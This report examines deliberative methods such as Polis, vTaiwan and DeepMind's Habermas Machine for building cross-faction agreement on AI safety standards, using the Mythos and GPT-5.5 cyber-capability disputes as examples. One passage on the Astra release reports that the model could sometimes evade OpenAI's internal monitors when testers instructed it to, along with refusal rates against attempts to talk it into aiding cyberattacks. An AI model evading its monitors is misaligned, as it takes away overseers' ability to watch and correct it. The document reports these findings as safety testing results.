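# Deliberative methods for reaching agreement across factions on AI safety standards

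## What has to be agreed, and between whom

Deliberative methods are structured procedures in which people who disagree exchange reasons and may revise their views before anyone votes or writes a rule. They include citizens' panels, anonymous rounds of expert estimates, negotiations between a regulator and the firms it regulates, and software that searches for statements with support on both sides of a divide. Organisers have tried them on disputes as different as a rainforest road in Australia and HIV prevention in Colorado. The newer dispute over AI safety concerns what a developer must do before it trains or releases a powerful AI model, and who decides that.

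### One test, two release decisions

In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No earlier model had completed it. With ten runs each, one extra success means very little. Despite the similar results, Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and gave it to selected organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, to find holes in their own systems. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available, as the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*.

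Outside experts disagree too. Anthropic had warned of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the model was a big deal but unlikely to be the end of the world. The test network had almost no defences, and Martin compared the result to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. If he is right about the test, the case for withholding the model is much weaker, though he did not say that Anthropic should have released it.

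Some of this dispute came from confusion about facts. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several comparisons had used an early version of Mythos, weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received. The Institute later ran a newer version, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Epoch AI estimated, with wide margins, that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber capability (3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three (1 to 5 months). Better measurement narrowed the dispute but could not settle it, because knowing how far a model is ahead of the trend is not enough to decide whether its developer may release it.

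### Standards, evaluations and thresholds

A safety standard is a shared, written requirement for how developers test, protect or release AI models. Some standards are voluntary, some are legally binding, and some fall in between, such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which a company can sign to show that it complies with the AI Act. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognised body", according to HL7 UK, a health-data standards group. A rule that one company writes for itself does not meet that definition, however strict it is.

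An evaluation, such as the simulated attack, is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A threshold is a point set in advance, beyond which a developer must accept more scrutiny, add safeguards or halt. For example, "three runs in ten" is an evaluation result, while "no public release above one run in ten" would be a threshold. People write thresholds in several different units, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion.

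A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) placed the frontier of the time at 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^24 would have been more cautious but would have burdened many harmless models, while one of 10^26 would have caught only models with capabilities nobody could yet predict. Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer knows the figure without testing anything. But better data and algorithms produce the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold becomes a less accurate indicator of danger over time. Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, therefore accept compute only as a first filter for finding models that need a closer look, not as a test of whether a risk is acceptable.

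A capability threshold specifies something a model is able to do. One example is OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only the goal. The definition of the term is not settled. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) define a capability threshold as covering the safeguards along with the ability, and note that other people mean the ability alone.

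Risk thresholds state a probability and a severity of harm. An invented example is "less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people". This is the most direct of the units, since harm is what everyone is worried about, but someone has to estimate the probability. Some writers also use the term for the boundaries between the EU AI Act's risk categories, but Koessler and colleagues object that the Act does not define them by likelihood and severity.

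A model crosses a red line if it has the forbidden ability, whatever safeguards its developer has added. Self-replication, where a model copies itself without permission, is a common candidate. OpenAI's Critical level is not a red line in this sense, because the company released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach that level, with extra safeguards in September 2026.

### The factions and what they stand to lose

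In this report, a faction is a group whose members share a position on AI safety or a stake in it, and tend to give similar answers. Six factions recur in these disputes.

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have revenue and reputation at stake. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on safety grounds, days after Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Commercial interest can push organisations to play risks up as well as down. Martin said that organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity, and Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, made a similar point about security vendors.

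Developers of open models publish models that anyone can download, run and alter. The form of a rule matters as much to them as its strictness. A requirement to monitor users, for example, would inconvenience a company that runs its model on its own servers but come close to banning open release. This may partly explain why, in a survey of 166 experts by Schuett and colleagues, private-sector respondents leaned against separate thresholds for open models while the others leaned in favour.

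Catastrophic-risk researchers study how AI could cause mass casualties or slip out of human control. Many have defended that concern in print for years, and a standard that treats it as speculative damages their standing and, in their view, reduces safety. Some of them work at the frontier companies, so the division between these two factions also exists within companies. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause.

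Campaigners on present harms and rights worry about problems such as facial recognition and algorithmic bias. They speak for people who are mostly absent when engineers discuss thresholds, such as a tenant rejected by a scoring system or a suspect misidentified by a camera. A standard that deals only with cyberattacks and pathogens does not help those people. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) examines the supposed gulf between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), the real disagreements do not fall neatly into those two camps.

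The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor popularized the description of AI as a "normal technology". People who hold this view expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and fear that rules written for a sudden catastrophe will concentrate power in a few licensed firms. Finally, governments are responsible for banks, hospitals and power grids that they often do not run. After the Mythos announcement, German banks consulted the authorities, and the Bank of England said that AI risk testing had intensified. Because governments also want the AI industry to prosper at home, they share interests with both sides.

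### Four meanings of agreement

Suppose a panel of 100 people votes on a proposed standard. Sixty work for developers, 25 are catastrophic-risk researchers and 15 are rights campaigners. The standard gets 55 votes from the developers' employees, 20 from the researchers and 3 from the campaigners.

Overall support is 78%, a large majority, but support within the three factions is 92%, 80% and 20%. The proposal therefore lacks cross-group endorsement, which means support within each faction separately. The overall figure mostly reflects whom the organisers invited. With a different mix of people, the same proposal could lose even if no faction changed its opinion. Requiring cross-group endorsement avoids that problem, but somebody must then decide what the groups are. If the campaigners and researchers were counted as one group, 23 of its 40 members would support the proposal, a majority of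 58%.

Standards bodies use a different test. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in an online dictionary of electrical engineering, reproduces the definition that ISO and its electrical counterpart share. Consensus is general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition" on matters of substance from any "important part" of the interests concerned, reached through a process that tries to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that it need not mean unanimity. Parties can therefore dislike the text, as long as no important one keeps opposing it. For the imaginary panel, consensus then depends on whether the twelve dissenting campaigners are an "important part" of the interests, and whether they have the money and staff to keep objecting through years of committee meetings. A company usually has these resources, but a small charity may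 stop objecting without having been persuaded.

People can also agree on a measure while disagreeing about why. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) described how participants in legal disputes agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it without settling the deeper principle. When an abstraction divides them, they move to something more particular. Stix and Maas proposed the same approach for AI policy. A catastrophic-risk researcher and a rights campaigner might both back outside testing, the first to catch a model that can design a pathogen and the second to catch one that discriminates.

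The philosopher John Rawls meant something more demanding by "overlapping consensus". People with different religious or moral outlooks must each support their society's basic institutions for moral reasons of their own, not because a truce suits them for now. Rawls distrusted truces because they break down when the balance of power shifts. Similarly, an AI developer that accepts a threshold only because it fears a harsher law has a reason to abandon it once that fear has gone.

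*Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) reports the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's doubt about the whole approach. Waldron argued that people who reach religious toleration by different routes end up with somewhat different versions of it, which diverge in exactly the hard cases where someone needs the principle. Outside testing of AI models seems open to the same problem. The researcher and the campaigner could both sign an agreement to require it, then disagree about a model that passes the pathogen test but fails the discrimination test.

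### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

Dryzek and Niemeyer propose looking for meta-consensus, which is agreement on what the dispute is about and can exist while people still disagree about the answer. Their main example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through protected rainforest in the far north of Australia. They found three positions on it.

| Group | What matters most | What the road does | Preferred policy |
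|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatists | The local community | Helps the community | Keep it |
| Preservationists | The environment | Damages the environment | Close it |
| Optimists | The environment, with the community also counting | Helps the environment | Keep it |

Pragmatists and Optimists want the same policy for different reasons, which is the kind of agreement Sunstein describes. Preservationists and Optimists share a first priority but want opposite policies because they disagree about the road's effects. The Optimists thought tourism would win the region more protectors. The dispute over Mythos and GPT-5.5 partly fits this second pattern, since two people can fear cyberattacks equally but disagree about whether wide release helps defenders or attackers more.

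Meta-consensus comes in three kinds. The normative kind exists when each side accepts the other's values as legitimate, without agreeing on which should take priority. In Colorado, a group of 60 to 70 people met repeatedly to advise the state on HIV policy. It included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. Neither side changed its values. They made progress once they had agreed in writing that prevention methods must suit communities with a range of moral views, and each side then consented to measures it disliked.

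Epistemic meta-consensus means accepting that the other side's factual beliefs are credible and relevant. The Mythos dispute had a fair amount of it, since Martin and Swire both took the model to be a significant advance and disagreed about how much followed from that. Preference meta-consensus is agreement on which options to consider and how to arrange them. On the Bloomfield Track, the options ranged from sealing the road to closing it, ordered by how much access they gave. If everyone has a favourite point on such a line and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction, preferences are "single-peaked", and majority votes between pairs of options cannot produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

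Options for an AI model can be ordered in a similar way, from open release, through release with safeguards and access for vetted users, to no release. Developers and catastrophic-risk researchers can argue about where on that scale a model should fall. But a campaigner who objects to police using the system, however few people have access to it, holds a position that is not on the scale. Offering only those four options therefore settles part of the dispute before deliberation starts.

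Meta-consensus is less demanding than agreement on the policy, so groups should be able to reach it more often, but it leaves the policy undecided. When a citizens' jury of twelve considered the Bloomfield Track, no option was initially the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end, seven wanted the road closed. Opinion had shifted toward one end of the range of options rather than the middle, but five jurors still preferred something else.

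### Why a threshold is harder than a principle

Most people in all six factions could probably sign the sentence "dangerous models need strong safeguards before release". It commits them to nothing until someone specifies which models are dangerous and which safeguards are strong. The weeks before the release of Astra are an example of what happens when someone has to define these terms.

First, applying a threshold requires a factual estimate. In early August 2026 OpenAI said only that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In further tests, Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known software flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new set of 20 recent ones. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. On 1 September, OpenAI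 concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. The company had taken most of a month to place its own model against its own threshold, and the wording still left room for judgement about how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened".

Somebody must also decide how much risk is tolerable, which test results alone cannot settle. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk Astra into helping with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. One reader might see a large improvement, with monitoring as a further layer of protection, while another might see roughly one attempt in twelve getting past the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to try. OpenAI judged the remaining risk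 acceptable and released the model, but someone who accepted the same findings could have decided otherwise.

Those who bear the burden of safety measures know who they are. OpenAI gave up weeks of development. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company also admitted that limits on Astra's cyber abilities would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses. A security team that loses a tool can present figures on the harm at a hearing, but the people whom the same limit saves from an attack won't attend because they will never know it protected them.

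All this fits poorly with Sunstein's advice to escape a dispute over abstractions by moving to particulars. That advice works when each side can support the particular measure for its own reasons, as it can with outside testing, up to a point. Moving to a numerical threshold doesn't avoid the abstract dispute, because choosing the number means choosing how much risk to accept and who pays. Sunstein's later *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) also allows for the reverse, in which people who cannot agree on cases may still agree on an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech", and it notes that constitutions depend on such agreement. Negotiators over AI standards can likewise write down the principle and leave the number for later.

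## Polis and Taiwan's rules for Uber

Polis, an open-source web application from 2012, groups people by how they vote, so nobody has to decide in advance who counts as a developer, a researcher or a campaigner, as somebody did for the imaginary panel of 100. It then ranks statements by bridging, meaning how well each one does across groups that usually disagree. Its best-known use was a 2015 public consultation on Uber, run by volunteers and officials in Taiwan. Anthropic later used it to collect rules for a chatbot from members of the public.

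### From votes to opinion groups

An organiser writes a prompt and usually adds a few "seed" statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add short statements of their own, ideally with one idea in each, but can't reply to anyone else's. Moderators may delete statements that are unclear, abusive or repetitive.

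Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who were all affiliated with the organisations behind the software, described in *Polis* how it processes votes. Polis puts the votes into a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, where agree is +1, disagree is −1 and pass is 0. Most people see only some of the statements, so the table has many gaps. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.

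With 98 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 98 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which participants differ most, then a second direction, at right angles to the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining difference as possible. Polis uses only these two directions to draw a flat map on which people who vote alike are close together. It fills in missing votes with averages, which pulls people who voted little toward the centre. To correct for this, the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of (all statements ÷ statements they voted on), so someone who voted on a quarter of the statements ends up twice as far out as they would otherwise be.

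Polis then uses a method called K-means to find clusters on the map. K-means assigns each person to the nearest of several group centres, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The software tries two to five groups, so it can never report a single group, and keeps the number that gives the best combination of closeness within groups and distance between them.

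### Scoring a statement across groups

For each statement, Polis estimates the chance that a member of a given group agrees with it. The estimate is (agrees + 1)/(votes + 2), counting only votes from that group, and a pass counts as a vote. The added 1 and 2 keep tiny samples from producing extreme results. If only one person in the group has voted on a statement, and that person agreed, the estimate is 2/3 rather than 100%. Polis multiplies the estimates for all the groups to get the statement's group-informed consensus score.

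Suppose there are two groups, A with 100 people and B with 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Agree in total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 of 100 | 5 of 20 | 71% | 81/102 × 6/22 = 0.22 |
| Y | 60 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 61/102 × 13/22 = 0.35 |

X wins an ordinary vote, but Y wins on Polis. Recruiting more people like those in A would not help X. Its score would still be 0.22 if 8,000 of 10,000 people in A agreed with it.

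A statement can score well without majority support in both groups, though. If 99 of 100 voters in A and 7 of 20 in B agreed with a third statement, it would score 0.36, slightly above Y. A statement that nobody has voted on scores 0.25, which is above X, because the estimate for each group starts at a half. Showing that opposed factions agree therefore requires checking the percentage who agree and the number of votes in each group, as well as the ranking.

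### The consultation on Uber

In 2014 protesters occupied government buildings in Taipei for more than three weeks over a trade deal with China. According to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), the government afterwards invited activists to create a better way to talk to young people, and a community of volunteer programmers called g0v built vTaiwan. vTaiwan combines online discussion of proposed laws with face-to-face meetings.

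Uber's uberX service let private car owners carry paying passengers, which the transport ministry regarded as running unlicensed taxis. Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who later became Taiwan's digital minister, said the existing vTaiwan process did not work for this case because its legitimacy depended on all the domestic stakeholders joining a working group and agreeing. Polis offered a way to start without meeting that condition.

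The organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers and bought Facebook advertisements to reach people of different regions and genders. Counts of turnout vary. Moats and Tseng, working from daily records of the consultation in *Sorting a Public*, counted 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes. Small and colleagues analysed the 1,238 participants and 98 statements that remained after moderation and the removal of people who had cast few votes.

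When voting officially opened on 15 July 2015, the algorithm sorted voters into four groups. There were three groups the next day and two the day after, one broadly for Uber and one against, and the number stayed at two until voting ended in mid-August. MIT Technology Review reported that within a few days the group against Uber was about twice the size of the other. Moats and Tseng found that by the end the group in favour seemed to be larger.

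The group against Uber agreed that the government should shut down uberX immediately and that unmarked private cars endangered the public. The group in favour thought that Uber's drivers were safer and that it already protected passengers sufficiently. But large majorities on both sides agreed that uberX drivers should have liability insurance for passengers, that regulation should be fair and protect no vested interest, and that Uber should give Taiwan a convincing proposal on tax. One participant, Irvin Chen, wrote that the government should use the occasion to make taxis improve to match Uber's quality. His statement received 95% agreement across all groups, according to *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, a translated repost of Tang's account.

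Agreement depended a good deal on wording. Small and colleagues noted that the group against Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but accepted that taxi services could be better. A fixed questionnaire might well have included only the first statement.

Daily records show that on 30 June, two weeks before voting opened, a moderator entered statements on drivers' insurance, local tax and drivers' freedom to work for several companies. All three ideas appeared in the final agreement. In the usual account, the two camps found these statements themselves, because they wanted votes from the other side and so wrote about things everyone could support, such as insurance, and refined the wording. The votes for these ideas were real, and Chen's statement came from a participant, so Polis did detect support on both sides. But the moderator's role makes the case weaker evidence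 that opponents will write statements both sides can support without help.

### What officials and companies had to do

On 27 August the organisers put the results to the people affected, and archive.tw (2015) published a transcript. Jaclyn Tsai, a cabinet minister, chaired the meeting. Transport, tax and commerce officials attended, along with three Uber representatives, the fleet company Taiwan Taxi, the head of a Taipei taxi association and several academics. Nearly 200 people watched online. The facilitator warned at the start that some of the six joint recommendations contradicted one another.

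A transport official, Uber and Taiwan Taxi could all accept "fair regulation", but each interpreted the results differently. The official argued that uberX was not sharing, because the driver had no journey of their own to share and Uber set the price and assigned the passenger. The official added that Taiwan already had too many taxis and that their drivers were poor. Uber's representatives said that 80 to 90% of participants wanted new regulations. They complained that the old ones required a rental company to have NT$5 million in capital and ten new cars, which made no sense for someone driving at weekends. Taiwan Taxi wanted existing law enforced, or else the same freedom as Uber to vary its fares.

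The state was mainly responsible for responding. Ministries taking part in vTaiwan promised to reply officially within seven days, and a minister could summon the relevant officials. That power was personal and political; Tang said in a 2020 interview on archive.tw that it had rested first with Tsai and then with Tang, and that no law required it.

Companies had less to fear. When a participant asked which insurer backed Uber's promised NT$20 million of cover, Uber's representatives did not name one, and the facilitator reminded the room that they did not have to answer immediately. But participants were told that the minister's office would review the policy, and Tsai ended by demanding to know Uber's income in Taiwan and whether it would pay the costs of claims. Both groups agreed on insurance, which probably made that demand harder to dismiss.

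Tang later described the outcome as a series of conditional offers. Uber would give the government its insurance terms. The taxi fleet would launch a new class of taxi if it could use flexible pricing, and the transport minister accepted. Independent drivers would work with Uber "tomorrow" if it cut its 20% commission to 2%.

### What became law

The dispute continued for more than a year after the consultation. In November 2016 the transport authorities said they would ask Apple and Google to remove Uber's apps from their stores (Fortune, 2016), and Uber published an open letter urging the president to let the people decide.

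Uber eventually became a registered taxi fleet that does not undercut metered fares. According to Tang, the new rules also no longer required taxis to be painted yellow and let them charge more when demand was high. Rural carers could form cooperatives and carry passengers under the same law.

Uber had wanted something different from the meeting. Someone on its side said that if Taiwan only wanted another taxi company, "that is a regret for us". The company lost on the main issue, whether private car owners could carry passengers outside the taxi system. None of the widely supported statements had settled that issue. The agreement on registration, insurance and better taxis gave the government an outline, but the government decided the main issue itself, and it had the power to shut the service down if Uber refused.

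Similarly, if AI developers and campaigners agreed on outside testing, someone with authority over the developers would still have to decide whether a model that failed could be released.

### How 26 cases turned into 26 laws

Admirers of vTaiwan often repeat that 80% of its issues led to government action. MIT Technology Review took the figure from vTaiwan's own website, which in August 2018 listed 26 cases and claimed "decisive government action" in 80% of them, or about 21.

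Action of that kind may not result in a law. In March 2016, about 450 people used vTaiwan to discuss online alcohol sales, after years of deadlock between merchants and groups worried about children. They agreed to allow sales through a few platforms, with payment by credit card and collection at convenience stores. The government had a draft bill in parliament by late April. Then a new administration took office, withdrew all pending bills and never revived this one.

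The figure of 26 also changed in meaning as people repeated it. In the 2020 interview, a questioner told Tang that his team regularly cited "26 pieces of legislation" and asked whether the number was still right. Tang replied, according to archive.tw, that it had not changed, though a few had since moved from draft to passed, so people had evidently been counting some drafts as legislation. Beth Noveck, who took part in that interview and directed the Governance Lab at New York University, still wrote afterwards of 26 pieces of national legislation.

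Noveck's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* quotes Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, as saying that nobody had used the platform for a major decision since 2018, and that legislators did not take it seriously because the government had no duty to adopt its recommendations. A bill with a clause obliging the cabinet to respond to such forums had failed. Tang said it failed on a technicality, because the clause did not fit plans for a new digital ministry.

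Tang also answered more broadly that vTaiwan was a prototype and that the government had built parts of it into Join, its own petition site. The evidence partly supports this. By January 2020 a network of officials had put 60 cases through a similar process. On Join, an agency that agrees to take part must give a point-by-point answer to any petition with more than 5,000 signatures, though this is a much weaker requirement than having to act on the petition. By October 2025 vTaiwan itself ran on volunteers without direct government support, according to a case study by the group People Powered, quoted in *vTaiwanは2025年現在は政府支援を受けていない* (2025).

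An AI developer that consulted the public about its own thresholds could praise the result and then ignore it, as Taiwan's cabinet was also free to do.

### Statements that win by saying little

Both groups in the Uber consultation largely agreed with the statement "Safety is the top priority." Hardly anyone could object to it, and it required no action from the ministry. Polis's formula gives high scores to such statements because the score depends only on agreement, not on what a statement would commit anyone to.

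Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026), in *Probably Approximately Consensus*, gave an example from AI. Everyone might approve of the statement "Historically most progress on AI has been made in academia" because they take it for granted. Agreement on whether companies should publish their models' code would mean more, because people argue about it.

Defenders of Polis can point out that some of the winning statements were concrete. The liability insurance requirement, for example, specified who must buy what, and participants pressed Uber hardest on it. Defenders can also argue that changing the subject is sometimes progress. More than 10,000 people voted on a Join proposal to cane drunk drivers, sexual offenders and child abusers. At first, some supported caning, some opposed it, and some thought it too lenient. The statements that drew support across these groups were about prevention,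 such as fitting cars with alcohol locks. Prevention may have been the better question to discuss, but people who believe that justice requires harsher punishment got no answer on whether to cane offenders.

Blair and colleagues proposed weighting agreement by how much people discuss a topic. In their model, opinions lie along a single line, which for AI might run from development without regulation to a permanent ban beyond some level of capability. Each person approves of a stretch of the line. The goal is to find the stretch where approvals most exceed disapprovals, giving more weight to places where people have written many statements, so a platitude on a topic few people raise adds little. But the method counts individuals rather than groups, so a large faction can outvote a small one, which Polis is meant to prevent.

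A simpler precaution would be to write several versions of the same statement, each committing people to more. The first could be "dangerous models need strong safeguards", the second "an outside body should test models before release", and the third a ban on releasing any model that completes a given simulated attack in more than 10% of runs. Support will probably fall as the wording gets stricter, and the people drafting a standard need to know at which version each faction stops agreeing. Polis suits the early versions better than the last because, as its developers acknowledge, it works poorly for narrow yes-or-no prompts and for ranking options.

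### Who votes, and who organises the voting

Anybody who heard about the Uber consultation could join it, but most people did not take part. The facilitator said that vTaiwan only took up issues on which most stakeholders were online. In its written response to the results, Uber reported that 81% of people who had used its service agreed with a statement about its safety, compared with 34% of those who had not. Overall agreement could therefore have been almost anywhere between those figures, depending on whom the advertisements reached. Uber attributed the gap partly to misunderstanding among non-users and promised to publicise its safety features.

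In the instructions on its *UberX 自用車載客* page, vTaiwan told participants that the system was meant to find the range of groups and the views they shared, not to count heads. The formula fits that purpose, because a group's size barely affects its weight. But a faction that doesn't take part has no weight, and 15 rights campaigners among 100 participants could easily end up in another faction's cluster.

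Giving small groups equal weight also makes them worth infiltrating. In the worked example, suppose ten supporters of X open accounts and vote as group B does on everything else, so the software places them in B. If they then agree with X and disagree with Y, X rises to 0.40 and Y drops to 0.24. The same ten accounts in group A would have left X at 0.22. Moats and Tseng reported some indication that advanced users already knew how to exploit the algorithm. Verified identities would help, and a closed panel of named experts would make infiltration difficult, though Polis needs at least dozens of people and works better with more.

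### Groups, or a line between them

As with the panel of 100, redrawing the groups can change the result. In the example of X and Y, suppose the software instead puts 40 members of A into a group with all 20 members of B. If those 40 vote like the rest of A, X now has 80% support in one group and 62% in the other, and scores 0.48. Y has 60% in both and scores 0.36, so X now wins instead of Y even though nobody has changed a vote.

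The map of participants in the Uber consultation looked more like a continuous spread with two poles than two separate clusters, and its two dimensions captured only about 28% of the variation in the votes. Moats and Tseng found many statements with support from both groups. They suspected that showing people two distinct camps might have hardened the division, since statements for and against Uber multiplied shortly after the algorithm settled on two groups. But they could not tell which caused which, and their diagrams left out the disagree votes, which may have made the camps look closer than they were.

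Community Notes, the system on the social network X for adding corrections to misleading posts, does without groups. Volunteers write notes and other volunteers rate how helpful they are. The algorithm places every rater and every note somewhere on a continuous axis, which it learns from the ratings, and models each rating as follows:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

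The rater intercept reflects how generous a person's ratings are in general. The product at the end accounts for viewpoint, and is large when the note and the rater lean the same way. The note intercept measures how helpful people find the note after the model has allowed for their generosity and viewpoint. X publishes a note if its intercept is above a threshold, which was about 0.4 in the original design.

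Suppose that the overall mean is 0.3, each rater is at +1 or −1 on the axis, and the raters' intercepts are all zero. The first note has an intercept of 0.15 and a factor of 0.45, so the model predicts a rating of 0.9 from one side and 0 from the other. The second has an intercept of 0.42 and a factor of zero, so the model predicts 0.72 from both sides. If nine raters in ten are at +1, the first note has the higher average, 0.81 against 0.72, but only the second passes.

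This avoids having to decide where to draw the boundary, but it also lets few notes through. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of the roughly 1.7 million notes written since 2021 had never reached the public. Some of those failed because they got too few ratings, not because people disagreed. A single axis also has no natural place for a campaigner whose concern is police use of a model, and neither does the scale from open release to no release.

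*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) objects that Polis protects only the groups it has identified in advance, and that bridging systems for social media lack formal guarantees. The paper, which is mainly about a system in which an AI drafts group statements, proposes a test that protects any set of people who happen to agree. A coalition can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it, and larger coalitions need a smaller share. A coalition with 30% of the participants needs to prefer about 70% of the alternatives, while one with 60% needs only 40%. The statements that no coalition can block make up the proportional veto core.

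On that test the 15 campaigners could stop a standard if they all ranked it below 85% of the options, whichever group the software had put them in, but not if they only somewhat disliked it. The result depends on which options are included, since a bad proposal looks tolerable among many extreme ones, and Chooi and colleagues accept that organisers must choose the options carefully. Their experiments used preferences simulated by a language model.

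### Votes without reasons

Polis has no reply button. Tang told MIT Technology Review that people who cannot reply to each other have much less motive to troll, and that they stop wasting time on divisive statements. The drawback is that participants don't have to explain why they disagree and don't hear why others do. The software processes only the votes, not the text of the statements, so it worked in Chinese without any changes.

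Participants in the Uber consultation still argued with one another. Moats and Tseng found series of statements that clearly responded to earlier ones, such as complaints about how Uber calculated fares after others had praised its prices. Some participants tried to change what the discussion was about by calling Uber an IT company or asking why the public should debate a service that was already illegal. Votes on such statements are hard to interpret, because agreeing might mean that the statement is true or that it is what people should be discussing.

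Polis is therefore at most the first stage of deliberation, and its developers present it as a source of material for later stages. In Taiwan the later stage was the August meeting, where people could question Uber face to face. The votes had shown that both groups wanted insurance, but people learned only at the meeting that Uber's NT$20 million of cover was a secondary international policy that applied when the driver's own insurance ran out, and that nobody had yet made a claim on it.

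## The Habermas Machine: group statements written by an AI mediator

The Habermas Machine, built by Google DeepMind, takes each participant's reasons as input and writes statements for the group. Polis, by contrast, ranks statements that participants write and doesn't use their reasons. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in the UK and reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, on their reading, thought that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

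The system copies the "caucus mediator", who meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept. Participants never talk to one another.

### From five opinions to one statement

A group usually has five members and spends about 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member has five minutes to write a private opinion, usually with reasons. These opinions average 65 words.

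A language model then writes 16 candidate group statements based on the five opinions. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank them. It takes one member's opinion and one candidate as input and gives a score, r, for how much that member would agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which DeepMind used to fit the scores to rankings by earlier participants, the chance that someone prefers statement a to statement b is:

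e^(r_a) / (e^(r_a) + e^(r_b))

If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the chance is about 73%.

The software treats the five predicted rankings as ballots and picks a winner by the Schulze voting rule. It repeats this to get several winners (four, according to Chooi and colleagues) and shows them to the group. The members rank these statements themselves, and the Schulze rule again determines the winner. Each member then writes a private critique of the winning statement. The language model writes revised versions based on the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement, and the members rank those too. Finally, they choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

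Participants therefore make the final decision, but only on statements that won the simulated election. If the second model is worse at predicting the views of people who write non-standard English, for example, those people may never see the candidate statement they would have preferred. In a later paper from the same team, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledged this problem and suggested showing people their predicted rankings so they can correct them.

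### The Schulze rule

The Schulze rule compares statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other by a majority wins. If no statement does, the rule also counts indirect wins, each of which is as strong as the weakest win in its chain. Suppose nine people vote, and A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. A beats C indirectly, through B, with a strength of 6 votes. C's direct win over A has only 5, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, and so wins, because its direct win over B has 7 votes and B's indirect win over A, through C, has only 5.

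DeepMind chose this rule because near-copies of a statement don't split the vote under it. A language model that writes 16 statements may well produce several that are almost the same. If people voted only for their first choice, five versions of a popular compromise could each get a few votes and lose to a less popular statement with no copies.

### Tests against human mediators

DeepMind recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement their group preferred, worth up to about half their base pay. In every round, the other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

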